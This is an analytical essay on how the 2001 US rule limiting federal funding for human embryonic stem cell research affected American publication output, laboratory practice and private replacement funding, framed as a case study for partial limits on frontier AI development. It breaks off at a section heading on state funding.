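# How research restrictions affect scientific output, researcher movement and substitute methods: the US stem cell rule and limits on AI development

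## The 2001 US rule on embryonic stem cell funding

On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the US government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells only if scientists used cell lines that already existed on that day. The rule stood until March 2009. It is the best-measured case of a partial limit on research, meaning one that restricts some funders, countries, activities or inputs and leaves the rest free. The case can help show how partial limits affect a field's output, its researchers, and other methods of reaching the same goal. These effects also matter for AI safety research (work on making AI systems safe), which could lose or gain if governments or companies partly limited the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

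### The cells, and the law before 2001

A human embryonic stem cell (hESC) comes from an embryo a few days old and can become any type of cell in the body (pluripotency). At that age the embryo is a hollow ball of about 150 cells, and about 30 cells clustered on its inner wall would form the body. To make a cell line, a scientist removes those inner cells and grows them in a dish, where they keep dividing without specializing. One line can supply many laboratories for years. Removing the inner cells destroys the embryo, which opponents of the research regard as a human life at its earliest stage.

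Making a line, known as derivation, uses up many embryos. James Thomson, a developmental biologist at the University of Wisconsin, needed 36 to establish the first five lines, according to MIT Technology Review's *Braving Medicine's Frontier* (2005), and a group in Virginia used more than 100 to make three. Thomson used surplus embryos donated by patients at fertility clinics.

Thomson published his result in November 1998. The university's announcement, *Wisconsin scientists culture elusive embryonic stem cells* (Devitt, 1998), named the California biotechnology company Geron as the backer and explained that federal law ruled out government money. That law, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, bars federal funds for creating human embryos for research and for any research that destroys them. Congress has attached it to the health budget every year since 1995. Thomson's regular laboratory ran on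 federal grants, so he fitted out a second one three kilometers away. He did most of the bench work there himself, because the grants also covered part of his technicians' salaries. Thomson estimated that the ban delayed his work by about a year (Whitaker, *James Thomson and the Holy Grail*).

The amendment covered work that destroys embryos. Because a cell line is not an embryo, the health department's chief lawyer concluded that federal money could pay for research on lines that somebody else had made. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had put a moratorium on such grants in January 1999 while it worked out conditions. After reading some 50,000 public comments, it lifted the moratorium on August 25, 2000, by issuing the *National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Research Using Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2000). Scientists still could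 not use federal money to derive lines, but they could now apply for money to study any line that came from frozen embryos left over from fertility treatment, provided that the donors had consented and nobody had paid them.

NIH never awarded a grant under these guidelines. It set a March 2001 deadline for applications but had received none when it published a fact sheet in January (NIH, 2001). Bush took office that month, put the plan on hold and ordered a review. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), an economic study of the rule, treats the months of uncertainty after the 2000 election as a first shock to American stem cell scientists and the August announcement as a second.

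### What the rule funded, excluded and left free

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) set three conditions for an eligible line. The donors had to have given informed consent, the embryo had to be a surplus one that a clinic had created solely for reproduction, and the donors could not have received any financial inducement. The announcement also required that removal of the cells had begun before August 9, 2001. Federal money could not be used to derive or study lines from embryos destroyed after that date, to create embryos for research, or to clone embryos. Two days after the announcement, Bush (2001) argued in *The President's Radio Address* that "the life and death decision has already been made" for the existing lines, so funding work on them would not encourage anyone to destroy more embryos.

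The amendment already prohibited federal funding for deriving stem cell lines, so Bush's rule mainly barred funding for research on new lines. The table compares what federal money could pay for under successive policies.

| Activity | NIH guidelines, August 2000 | Bush rule, August 2001 | After the repeal, March 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a new line | No | No | No |
| Using a line that existed on August 9, 2001 | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | Yes, if it met new NIH guidelines |
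| Using a later line | Yes, with conditions | No | Yes, if it met new NIH guidelines |

The rule applied only to federal funding. Companies, charities and state governments could still pay for any of these activities unless state law forbade it, as Louisiana's did. For this reason, *The Stem Cell Debates*, a long defense of the rule in The New Atlantis, objects to the word "ban", which Bush's opponents used freely in the 2004 election. The objection is legally correct. Several countries were stricter than the United States. Germany made derivation illegal, and Italy, Austria and Ireland did not permit research even on existing lines. Britain, Israel, Sweden and Singapore were more permissive, so American scientists could look for partners there.

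Congress passed bills to remove the cut-off date in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both. President Barack Obama revoked the rule by executive order on March 9, 2009. Johnson and Williams (2009) noted in *Stem Cell Research*, a briefing for Congress, that the order made hundreds of newer lines available for federally funded research but could not override the Dickey-Wicker amendment, so federal money still could not pay for deriving new lines. NPR's *Obama Policy Shelves Most Bush-Era Stem Cell Lines* reported that most of the lines approved under Bush were at first ineligible under Obama's policy.

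### First federal money and a restriction at once

Whether the rule was an expansion or a restriction depends on the comparison. It was an increase over earlier federal funding for hESC research, which had been zero. NIH began taking applications under the new terms only in November 2001, and NIH's *Notice of Extended Receipt Date and Supplemental Information Guidance* (2001) barred grantees from spending anything for another 30 days. The rule was a cut compared with the August 2000 guidelines, which scientists had expected to take effect, and a limit on materials compared with what scientists in London or Haifa could use. Furman and colleagues concede that the policy can be read either as targeted funding or as a restriction. They choose the second reading because they are asking how American scientists fared relative to foreign ones and to their own earlier prospects. That choice is reasonable,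 but an estimate of "lost" research made on this basis doesn't show what would have happened if the federal government had continued to fund none.

Federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research was small at first. In 2005, the federal government spent roughly $550 million on stem cell research of all kinds, and about $24 million of that, a little over 4 percent, went to human embryonic cells. Most of the rest paid for work on adult and animal cells, which did not raise the same objection. *Who's funding stem cell research?* (Fossett, 2007) puts the 2007 figure at about $40 million out of $640 million. In fiscal 2008 it was $88 million out of $938 million, though some of that increase may come from a change in NIH's counting method that year. The New Atlantis puts the total for the whole period under Bush at $294 million.

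### Few usable lines

Bush spoke of more than 60 existing lines. NIH eventually listed 78 as eligible, but eligible meant only that the paperwork was in order. Some were cells that nobody had yet grown into a stable, well-described line, and others belonged to laboratories that would not or could not ship them. In spring 2002 a federally funded scientist could buy one or two lines, according to NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. By September 2003 there were 12 available, after NIH had paid the owners to bring their cells up to distribution quality. Thomson's guess soon after the announcement, "a dozen, at best", was about right for the first two years, but the number finally reached 21.

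Willy Lensch, a stem cell researcher in Boston, wrote to laboratories from San Francisco to Melbourne asking for samples, and after six months had received only one line. An Australian group was willing to help, but it would have had to certify that its cells were free of foot-and-mouth disease, and nobody had tested them. The University of California, San Francisco, wanted to own whatever he made from its cells. Patents and licensing terms would have slowed American laboratories under any funding policy, and a Wisconsin foundation held Thomson's patents only in the United States. But the rule stopped federally funded scientists from switching to a newer line when an owner was unhelpful.

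The quality of the cells was a separate problem. Early hESC lines grew on a layer of mouse cells, which kept them from specializing. *Stem Cell Promise, Interrupted* (2007) describes how human cells can absorb mouse molecules, which might lead a patient's immune system to reject them. Scientists later learned to grow lines without mouse cells, but those lines were too new to qualify for federal money. Cell lines also pick up genetic errors as they divide, so their quality declines with age.

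The rule probably held back research, as opposed to treatment, less than the count of 21 lines suggests. The White House (2006) pointed to more than 700 shipments of approved cells since 2001. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* notes that scientists worldwide, including those under no such rule, did the great majority of their studies on a handful of lines, above all Thomson's. Scientists studying how a stem cell becomes a neuron could often use an old line, but those who wanted cells for a patient, or cells carrying a particular inherited disease, had more reason to want a new one. Thomson called the shortage a big problem for the future but was content, for the moment, that basic research could start.

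### Separate rooms and separate accounts

A laboratory could use private money to work with newer lines if it kept federal money out of that work. NIH's guidance did not require a separate laboratory, contrary to the common account. Furman and colleagues, for example, write that scientists with both kinds of funding had to set up physically distinct laboratories. Scientists could even derive new lines in their usual university laboratory, as long as they charged every cost to a non-federal source and the university deducted the matching share of its overheads from what it billed the government. Those costs included staff hours, culture dishes, and travel to conferences to present the results.

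NIH published this advice only on March 29, 2002. *US stem cell rules clarified* (Brickley, 2002) reported that, until then, university lawyers had feared that a single misplaced federal dollar could endanger all of an institution's federal funding. Universities got nearly two-thirds of their research budgets from the federal government, so caution cost them less than losing that money would have, and much of the caution continued after the advice came out. Harvard built a complete second facility with new equipment for one team. Children's Hospital Boston set aside isolated rooms, and *Science That the Government Doesn't Want to Exist* (Hall, 2007) reported that every item in them, down to the wastebaskets, had an "NP" sticker, for "nonpresidential". Research instruments can cost up to a million dollars per scientist, and laboratories normally save money by sharing them. But federal grants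 had paid for part of most shared instruments, which made sharing risky.

Other universities used accounting to separate the costs. The University of California, Los Angeles, split them by the time its staff spent on each kind of stem cell line, according to California Healthline's *Federal Funding Rules Complicate Stem Cell Research*. The University of Minnesota's research office told Inside Higher Ed that the university subtracted even lighting costs from what it billed the government and had to duplicate little equipment.

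The size of the burden depended on how nervous an institution's lawyers were and how much private money it could raise. In *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told Wilkie that he was limiting his effort in the field because the work took time and resources from other things. Harvard could pay for a second laboratory, but scientists at poorer universities had fewer ways to work around the rule, which is a reason to expect its effects to differ across institutions.

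### How to measure what such a rule did

The simplest measure of the rule's effect is publication share, the percentage of a field's papers that have authors in a given country. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) takes a similar approach. A fall in the American share of human embryonic stem cell papers after 2001 may be due to the rule, but the American share of papers in many sciences was falling in those years anyway, as China, South Korea and others published more.

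A comparison field helps with this. It should resemble the restricted field in age, prestige and pace, and the rule should not touch it. Furman and colleagues chose RNA interference (RNAi), a way of silencing genes that scientists discovered in 1998, the same year as Thomson's cells. Whatever else changed after 2001, from the growth of Asian science to the attacks of September 11, presumably affected both fields. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the unrestricted field from the change in the restricted one:

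effect = (restricted after − restricted before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In an invented example, American laboratories publish 10 papers a year in the restricted field before a rule and 14 after it, while their output in the comparison field rises from 10 to 20. The effect is (14 − 10) − (20 − 10) = −6. The expected output in the restricted field without the rule is 20 papers, so actual output is 30 percent below expectation, even though it grew. This is why defenders of the Bush rule could truthfully say that American stem cell papers increased every year, while Furman and colleagues estimated that US research was 35 to 40 percent below its expected level in the rule's aftermath.

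The study counts citations. It tracks later papers that cite a set of founding hESC and RNAi papers from 1998 to 2000, on the assumption that anyone building on the early work will cite it. It also compares American authors with foreign ones.

The method depends on the assumption that the two fields would have moved in parallel without the rule, which nobody can observe directly. RNAi might have been growing faster anyway. If discouraged stem cell scientists switched to RNAi, they would have enlarged the comparison field and made the loss look bigger than it was. Foreign laboratories could also have gained from American hesitation, which would widen the gap between the countries without any further loss in the United States. Furman and colleagues also acknowledge that counting citations to the founding papers works badly when a policy pushes scientists into an entirely new line of research,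 because they may stop citing those papers.

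## Publication output and the US share

Researchers started counting stem cell papers while the rule was still in force. Some found that American science had fallen well behind, others found that it had held its place, and one set of figures can support the claim that it gained ground. They mostly counted the same literature but disagreed about which papers belong to the field, which country gets credit for a joint paper, and what would have happened without the rule.

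### The first warnings

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, searched a citation database for papers published between November 1998 and the end of 2004. Of the 1,392 papers the search returned, only 132 reported experiments with human embryonic stem cells or the making of new lines, and 17 of those came out before 2002. A gap between American and foreign output then opened, and Owen-Smith and McCormick warned that "a storm is brewing" for American stem cell science. In the study's comparison of journals, 32 papers from 2002 to 2004 had only American authors, 53 had only foreign authors, and 23 came from international teams.

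Those numbers are weaker evidence than the warning suggests. They compare the US with all other countries combined, and without figures from a second field, it is impossible to tell whether 32 papers against 53 is a poor result. The 23 international papers could shift the comparison in either direction. American institutions were also still entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones. Of the institutions that published their first paper with the cells, 11 of 24 were American in 2003 and 21 of 50 in 2004.

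In *Trends in the geographic distribution of human embryonic stem-cell research* (2005), science policy researcher Aaron Levine compared the US share of publications in that field with the US share in five less contentious areas of biomedicine, measuring each field over the six years after its key discovery. The US share was significantly lower in stem cell research. It dropped sharply in 2003 and stayed near that level in 2004.

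Levine's larger follow-up, *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (2008), examined all 1,112 research articles through 2006 that cited Thomson's 1998 paper. Levine assigned each article to the country of its corresponding author, usually the head of the laboratory. American groups wrote 36 percent of these articles, compared with 47 percent of the 1,951 articles that cited the founding RNAi paper and an average of 46 percent of the articles that cited each of 50 prominent papers in molecular biology and genetics from the same year. By this measure, the United States was both the largest producer of stem cell research and the largest underperformer. Israel's share of stem cell research was 6.5 times its share of the control research, and Singapore's was 8.8 times its share.

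With two comparison sets, Levine could separate national weaknesses from problems specific to stem cells. Japan and France fell short in both stem cells and RNAi, which suggests a general weakness in how they take up new biomedical techniques. The United States fell short only in stem cells. Levine was cautious about the cause, because American work might have moved into companies, where scientists have less reason to publish. Some company scientists did publish, and Geron ranks fifth among American institutions after 2001 in Furman and colleagues' data, just behind Stanford. A bigger problem is that a cumulative share from 1998 to 2006 mixes papers from before and after the rule, so the shortfall could predate it.

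### A deep fall and a partial recovery

Furman and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison of citations to core articles on stem cells and RNAi. For stem cells, they used an NIH scientific review from June 2001, which named 110 seminal articles on stem cells of all kinds. Seventeen dealt with human embryonic cells, and the citation database covered 16 of those. For RNAi, they took 51 articles from a list published by Ambion, a company selling RNAi products. They counted how many papers citing each core article in each year from 1996 to 2007 had an American corresponding author and how many had a foreign one.

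Their statistical model adjusts for each core article's popularity and age and for the calendar year, and produces a ratio for American follow-on work. A ratio of 1 means the balance between American and foreign citations was what the RNAi pattern would predict, and a ratio of 0.5 means American follow-on work was at half that level.

| Year | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
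|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.635 | 0.891 | 0.491 | 0.425 | 0.402 | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0.659 | 0.793 |

In the version that groups the years, American follow-on work was 51 percent below the prediction in 2001, 59 percent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable, but this does not establish a full recovery. The central estimate for 2007 is still 21 percent below the prediction, and the reported standard error allows for anything from about 48 percent below to 20 percent above. The recovery came largely from elite universities and from papers with foreign co-authors.

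The table also shows that the ratio was 0.635 in 1999, two years before the rule, which is lower than in any year from 2004 on. This may be a chance result in a very young field. But if a ratio that low can occur without the rule, the 29 percent shortfall of 2004 to 2007 is poor evidence of a lasting effect. The fall in 2002 and 2003, however, is much deeper than anything before 2001.

Furman and colleagues repeated the calculation with other comparisons. One used papers published next to the core articles in the same journals, and another used 93 core articles on adult and animal stem cells from the same NIH review.

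| Comparison | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNAi | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| RNAi, counting any paper with an American author | −51% | −52% | −27% |
| Neighboring papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

The dip in 2002 and 2003 appears in every row. The other results depend on which comparison is used, and none of them holds when the comparison is with other stem cell research.

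These estimates all concern where research took place. Worldwide, research building on the core stem cell articles did not fall measurably behind similar follow-on research in RNAi, so there is no sign in the data that the US rule slowed the field as a whole.

The data contain 442 American citations to the core stem cell articles by the end of 2001, when, by Owen-Smith and McCormick's count, only 17 papers worldwide had used human embryonic stem cells. Nearly all of that early "follow-on research" must therefore have come from people who were not experimenting with the cells. Part of the reason is that the core articles must include older work on related subjects, since their average publication year is 1995, three years before Thomson announced his cells. The estimate measures how far American scientists took up a body of ideas, not how many experiments they did with the cells.

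### Counting the experiments

For *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* (2010), Löser, Schirm and colleagues at the Robert Koch Institute in Berlin went through nearly 6,000 search results by hand. They excluded reviews, commentaries, ethics papers, mouse studies and summaries of known methods, which left 989 papers from 1998 to 2008 that reported original experiments. American groups had produced 41.1 percent of these papers, followed by British groups with 9.5 percent and Israeli groups with 7.2 percent. The American share had stayed close to 40 percent for six years while the field grew greatly.

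Löser and colleagues thought that Levine had counted the wrong papers, because articles citing Thomson include reviews and commentaries, and many later experimental papers no longer cite him. The second objection also applies to Furman's study, though less strongly, because that study follows 16 core articles and a paper has to cite only one of them. These objections could explain an American shortfall only if American authors dropped the old citations sooner than foreign authors did, or if foreign authors wrote more of the reviews and commentaries, and nobody has shown that either happened.

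*Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) updated the count through 2011. American groups wrote 185 of the 449 papers from 2002 to 2006 (41.2 percent) and 714 of the 1,716 papers from 2007 to 2011 (41.6 percent). Their share was 45 percent in 2003, when Levine saw it fall and Furman's ratio reached its lowest point. But only 31 experimental papers were published worldwide that year, 14 of them American, so three papers more or fewer would change the share by several percentage points.

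The Berlin group was responding to *The race is on* (DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues, 2012), which reported that American publication slowed relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010 and declined in 2010. DeRouen's team blamed lingering "embargo" effects of the Bush rule. Löser and colleagues objected that three years are too few to establish a trend, and that papers published by 2010 are weak evidence about a funding policy that changed in the second half of 2009. The two groups had collections of similar size and probably used different inclusion rules, but the Berlin group could not check because DeRouen's data were not public. On the available evidence, Löser's ten-year series is the better guide, and it shows a moderate outlier in 2009 but no downward trend.

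The steady US share of 41 percent doesn't prove that the rule was harmless. Löser's count has no comparison field, so it can't be used to rule out a higher share without the rule, say 50 percent. Löser's group acknowledges that the funding policy may have delayed American output after 2001.

Vakili and colleagues used a much larger collection of papers and included comparison fields. From Scopus, a database of scientific publications, they took 79,939 articles on stem cells published between 1980 and 2010 and identified 1,847 on human embryonic stem cells. They compared these with the remaining stem cell papers and with 13,813 papers on RNAi. The US share was 34 percent for human embryonic stem cells, 34 percent for RNAi and 29 percent for other stem cell research over the same years (31 percent counting from 1980). They concluded that the rule had no significant aggregate effect on American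 research, apart from an early lag that lasted until state money became available in 2005.

This is good evidence against a large permanent loss, but it can hardly detect a temporary one, because only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's announcement. If the rule had prevented 20 American papers in that period, the loss would have been severe for such a small field, yet adding them back would raise the American share of the whole collection by less than one percentage point. The fall Furman found in 2002 and 2003 and Vakili's 34 percent can therefore both be right. The two studies do conflict over 2004 to 2007. Furman's RNAi comparison still shows a shortfall of 29 percent in those years, but Furman's second comparison, with other stem cell research, supports Vakili's result.

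Vakili and colleagues also grouped the other countries by their laws. Ten countries with constraints on the research, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, produced 28 percent of other stem cell papers and 25 percent of RNAi papers, but only 11 percent of papers on human embryonic cells. Germany's share was 4 percent, against 8 and 7 percent in the comparison fields. The US share showed no such difference, which suggests that a legal prohibition reduces a country's output much more than a limit on one funder does. The grouping is rough, since some countries changed their laws during the study period. The strictness of a country's laws also does not determine whether its output grows. Löser and colleagues found that German output grew between 2007 and 2011, while Israel and Singapore, which had permissive laws, published about as much at the end of the period as at the start.

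### Splitting the field by task

The rule most affected scientists who needed new stem cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, therefore examined whether total publication counts hid a decline in one kind of research.

They used the same search words as Owen-Smith and McCormick and kept the papers that were also in PubMed, the main index of medical research. They then asked three stem cell scientists in South Korea to check the list. This gave them 993 papers from 1998 to 2008, which they sorted by subject terms into derivation, differentiation (how the cells become specialized) and medical application. A paper could fall into more than one group. Differentiation was by far the largest group, with 618 papers, and derivation was the smallest, with 94.

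| US share | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 25.0% | 13.9% | 27.3% |
| Differentiation | 25.0% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| All hESC papers | 22.2% | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| RNAi papers | 47.4% | 39.4% | 34.4% |

The American share of derivation papers fell by almost half after the rule, while the American share of differentiation papers rose. Over the same years, China's and Britain's shares of derivation papers each rose by nearly 17 percentage points, and South Korea's rose by about 8. Moon and Cho conclude that American scientists were right to feel they were losing ground, but only in the part of the field the policy targeted.

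The fall in the US share from 25 to 13.9 percent is based on very few papers. Moon and Cho report two American derivation papers in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. Dividing these by the shares gives totals of 8, 36 and 110. If Americans had published one derivation paper instead of two before 2002, their share in the first period would have been 14 percent and would have hardly fallen in the second.

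A comparison within the second period is more convincing. Americans received five of the 36 credits for derivation between 2002 and 2005, but would have received about 11 if they had contributed at the same rate as in the field as a whole. Moon and Cho calculate a 2 percent probability of a result that low by chance. Independent evidence from Owen-Smith and McCormick supports this. Only 19 of the 132 papers they examined described making or using lines that NIH had not approved, and much of that work came from abroad or from international teams.

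The cause of the derivation gap is less clear than Moon and Cho suggest. They write that the Bush policy prohibited derivation with federal funds, but the Dickey-Wicker amendment had already done that. The policy contributed indirectly, by removing federally funded demand for new lines. American scientists may also have had less need of new lines, since they had the Wisconsin cells from the start. Moon and Cho reject this explanation because only 21 of the approved lines were usable, but that answers it only partly. British and Canadian scientists were free to use newer lines, yet Löser and colleagues found that 75 percent of British papers and 90 percent of Canadian ones still relied on the Wisconsin lines.

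Vakili and colleagues accept the derivation result but argue that it hardly affects the total. Over the whole period, the American share of derivation papers was about 6 percentage points below the American share of the field, and derivation made up less than a tenth of all papers. The arithmetic is correct, but derivation may deserve more weight than its share of papers, because a single new line can be used in hundreds of later studies.

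### One dataset, the opposite sign

Moon and Cho's figures for the whole field allow a simple difference-in-differences estimate. The American share of stem cell papers went from 22.2 to 29.7 percent between the first two periods, and the share of RNAi papers went from 47.4 to 39.4 percent:

(29.7 − 22.2) − (39.4 − 47.4) = 7.5 + 8.0 = +15.5 points

Taken at face value, the estimate implies that the rule restricting US stem cell research raised the US share of the field by 15.5 percentage points. Furman's method, with the same comparison field and nearly the same years, gives a loss of more than half in 2002 and 2003.

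Much of the contradiction comes from the starting share of 22.2 percent, which is based on 14 American papers in four years. Seven more American papers in those years would have cancelled the rise in the stem cell share, and about 16 more would have cancelled the entire 15.5 points. Furman's citation counts give a much larger sample for the same years, but they include hundreds of papers by people who never handled the cells.

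The studies also divide the years differently. Moon and Cho include 2001 in the "before" period, while Furman treats it as the first year of the decline. If US output did fall in 2001, Moon and Cho's baseline is too low and the later rise is partly a rebound.

Another problem with Moon and Cho's comparison is that they selected the two sets of papers differently. They found the stem cell papers by keyword, but their RNAi papers are the 2,553 articles that cite the founding RNAi paper. As a technique becomes routine, many users stop citing its discoverers, so a set based on citations gradually misses more of the field. The eight-point fall in the American share of RNAi papers may partly reflect a difference in how often American and other researchers kept citing the founding paper. Vakili searched for RNAi papers by subject but reports only one American share for the whole period, which can't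 be used to check the trend.

The table below sets out the definitions behind each total.

| Study | What counts as a stem cell paper | Who gets the credit | Papers | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | Cites Thomson's 1998 paper | Corresponding author's country | 1,112, to 2006 | 36% |
| Löser and colleagues | Reports an experiment with the cells | Corresponding author's country | 989, to 2008 | 41% |
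| Moon and Cho | Matches keywords | Every author's country | 993, to 2008 | 30% |
| Vakili and colleagues | Matches a search of titles and abstracts | Every author's country | 1,847, to 2010 | 34% |

Moon and Cho put the US share at 30 percent and Löser puts it at 41 percent for the same 11 years. The difference comes mainly from how they credit papers, as shown in the column on credit. Moon and Cho count a paper with authors in three countries once for each country, and their percentages are shares of all those credits. An American author appears on 423 of their 993 papers, or 43 percent, which is close to Löser's figure.

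In Moon and Cho's data, the American share of stem cell papers was 25 percentage points below the American share of RNAi papers in 1998–2001, 10 points below in 2002–2005, and less than 4 points below in 2006–2008. The stem cell share was therefore lower throughout, as Levine found, and the gap had nearly closed by the end, as Furman found. Stem cells were unusual in that the Americans had no early lead. In RNAi, they started with almost half of the papers and then lost share as the technique spread. The same thing happened later with induced pluripotent stem cells (adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones), where the American share fell from 67 percent in 2008 to 49 percent in 2011, according to Löser and colleagues.

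The rule of August 2001 can't explain why that lead was missing between 1998 and 2001. The lack of federal money might explain it, as might the shortage of cells and of people who knew how to keep them alive. If the lack of money was the cause, then some of the later rise in the American share is a real effect of the first federal grants, and Moon and Cho's positive sign is more plausible than it looks.

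### The fall that came too early

The 51 percent drop in 2001 is the weakest evidence against the rule. Bush announced the rule in August of that year, and Furman and colleagues estimate that projects take six months to a year to reach publication, so it could hardly have affected anything published before 2002. They attribute the drop to uncertainty after the November 2000 election.

Uncertainty after the election can hardly explain the drop for the whole of 2001, given their own assumption that a paper appears six to twelve months after its project starts. A paper published in January 2001 would have started between January and July 2000, before the election and before NIH had issued its guidelines. Only papers from about the middle of 2001 onward could come from projects that scientists chose after the election. No project already under way lost federal money, because none had any. Uncertainty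 may well have put people off, and citations could react faster than laboratory work because a commentary or review takes less time to write than an experiment takes to run. Even so, the drop in 2001 was nearly as deep as that of the next two years, which suggests that something else was already lowering the ratio. One plausible cause is the growth of the few foreign laboratories that had their own cells, which would have continued into 2002 and 2003.

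The 2001 drop is smaller and no longer statistically significant when the comparison is other stem cell research. Levine's first study dates the sharp fall to 2003, which fits a rule announced in August 2001 much better than a drop in 2001 does. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the uncertainty that came before it. The years 2002 and 2003 are therefore more reliable evidence than 2001 of what a partial limit does.

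### Is any comparison field clean?

RNAi has the advantage as a comparison field that few laboratories could switch between it and stem cells, but its critics say it is too different. Löser and colleagues point out that RNAi takes only common molecular biology skills, whereas stem cell research needs scarce material and special training, and that in their own experience both needs held the stem cell field back. This is a good explanation of why RNAi grew faster, but a weaker objection to Furman's estimate, which compares American with foreign authors within each field, so that slow growth everywhere cancels out. The difference would matter only if the shortage of cells and training held back Americans more than foreigners. It could have, because more of the early expertise in stem cells was abroad. Only five of the 16 core stem cell articles had an American corresponding author and four had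 an Israeli one, while 34 of the 51 RNAi articles had an American one.

Other stem cell research is closer than RNAi to human embryonic stem cell work in skills and materials, but Furman and colleagues reject it as their main comparison because a scientist who gave up on human embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse or adult ones. Such switching would make the loss look larger than it was. The loss looks smaller with this comparison than with RNAi, so switching can't explain the difference.

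The effect would be tiny in Vakili's data, which contain 64,047 other stem cell papers from 1999 to 2010. Even if a thousand of those were American papers that would otherwise have dealt with human embryonic cells, they would inflate the American share of other stem cell research by about one percentage point.

A comparison with other stem cell research could also understate the damage, because many laboratories used several kinds of stem cells and the dispute over embryos may have discouraged American stem cell research in general. Furman and colleagues did find that the American share of work citing the other stem cell articles declined from 2003, with no such decline in RNAi between 2001 and 2003. But Asian governments may have been investing in stem cells of every kind, and the Bush rule may have had little to do with the decline. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right,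 so the true shortfall in follow-on research, broadly defined, in 2002 and 2003 was probably between 36 and 59 percent, the estimates from the two comparisons.

### What holds under every count

American groups published more papers than those of any other country under any definition of the field. In the counts by Löser, Vakili, and Moon and Cho, they published at least three times as many as British groups, which came second. Their experimental output also kept growing, from 14 papers in 2003 to 174 in 2011 in Löser and colleagues' count. None of the studies supports the prediction, common in 2001, that the United States would cease to be one of the leading countries in the field.

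The early shortfall is less robust. Furman's team found it with every comparison field they tried, and Vakili's team saw a lag in the same years. But it disappears when only papers reporting actual experiments are counted, since the American share of these in 2003 was as high as in any later year that Löser's group reports. The derivation gap is based on one classification and five American papers, although the evidence on unapproved lines is consistent with it.

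There is no sign that the American papers got worse. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that from 2002 to 2004 they appeared in journals with an average impact factor (the number of citations a typical article in the journal receives) of 15.8, against 8.7 for foreign papers. They note that this comparison slightly overstates the American lead, because the foreign group includes papers in national journals where an established Western scientist would seldom publish. Counting citations to individual papers avoids that problem, and Löser and colleagues found that American groups wrote 15 of the 20 stem cell papers that other scientists cited most in 2008.

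All of these measures count only papers that were written, so they miss discoveries that were never made. They also count a study on an old line as a full replacement for the study its author would rather have done. Lines that carry an inherited disease are the clearest example. Scientists usually make them from embryos that a fertility clinic has found to be affected, and use them to watch how the disease develops. Löser and colleagues counted 27 such lines worldwide at the end of 2005 and 116 in November 2009. Until 2009, an American scientist could not use a federal grant to study the newer ones. If she worked on one of Thomson's healthy lines instead, the publication counts would show no loss.

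## Replacement money and foreign co-authors

American stem cell research made up much of its early shortfall while the rule was still in force. Companies, charities, universities and a few states paid for the work, and many American scientists published with colleagues abroad. These sources of funding and collaborations began at different times, so their dates help narrow down which could have caused the recovery that began in 2004.

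### Companies and donors

Private money funded the field first. Geron, Thomson's original backer, continued to support his laboratory after 1998. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. OKs first stem cell study for spinal injury* reports that Geron had spent at least $100 million on the cells by the time regulators cleared its first clinical trial. That is about a third of what NIH spent on them in the whole Bush period. From 2002 to 2007, Geron scientists led 47 papers that cited the core stem cell articles, up from seven in the previous six years, according to data from Furman and colleagues.

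Harvard also started before the rule. Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist, won money from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, in November 2000 and began building a separate laboratory in early 2001, according to *100 years biochemical sciences tutorial*, a history from Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology. Melton wanted to derive new lines, and the Dickey-Wicker amendment already ruled out federal money for that. Harvard and the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation paid the rest, as Lawrence Journal-World's *Harvard begins freely sharing stem cell research* reported. In March 2004 Melton announced 17 new lines and offered them free to other scientists (Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Stem Cell Institute Hosts Inaugural Symposia* (2004)). This was a large addition to the supply, since NIH's list of usable lines never grew beyond 21. But American scientists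 who accepted the cells still needed non-federal money to work on them.

The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded the same year, was meant to supply some of that money. The table combines figures from Furman and colleagues, The Harvard Crimson's *Culturing support for stem cells*, and Balakrishna's *Stem Cell Institute Aids Cooperation*.

| Year | Raised since founding | Paid out |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Over $30 million by June | Nearly $1.8 million in first research grants |
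| 2006 | About $50 million | |
| 2007 | $60 million | $15–20 million a year in total spending |
| 2009 | | $15.6 million in research funds, partly from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline |

Donors gave quickly, but the money took two or three years to reach laboratories in large amounts. It also had to be shared widely, because the institute linked 119 laboratories and supported work on all kinds of stem cells. Melton complained in 2007 that "we have many more good ideas than funds".

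Nobody has a good national total for private money. Furman and colleagues judge from public pledges that it roughly matched federal spending on the cells in the years after 2001, which would mean tens of millions of dollars a year. The Rockefeller Institute of Government, a research institute in New York State, gave a much larger estimate of $1.7 billion from private foundations, along with $3.3 billion from states, according to Wayne State University's *State private sources fund most stem cell research* (2007). These sums probably include money promised for many years ahead. The state figure must, because $3 billion of it is for California's program, which had barely begun to sell its bonds.

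### California and the other states

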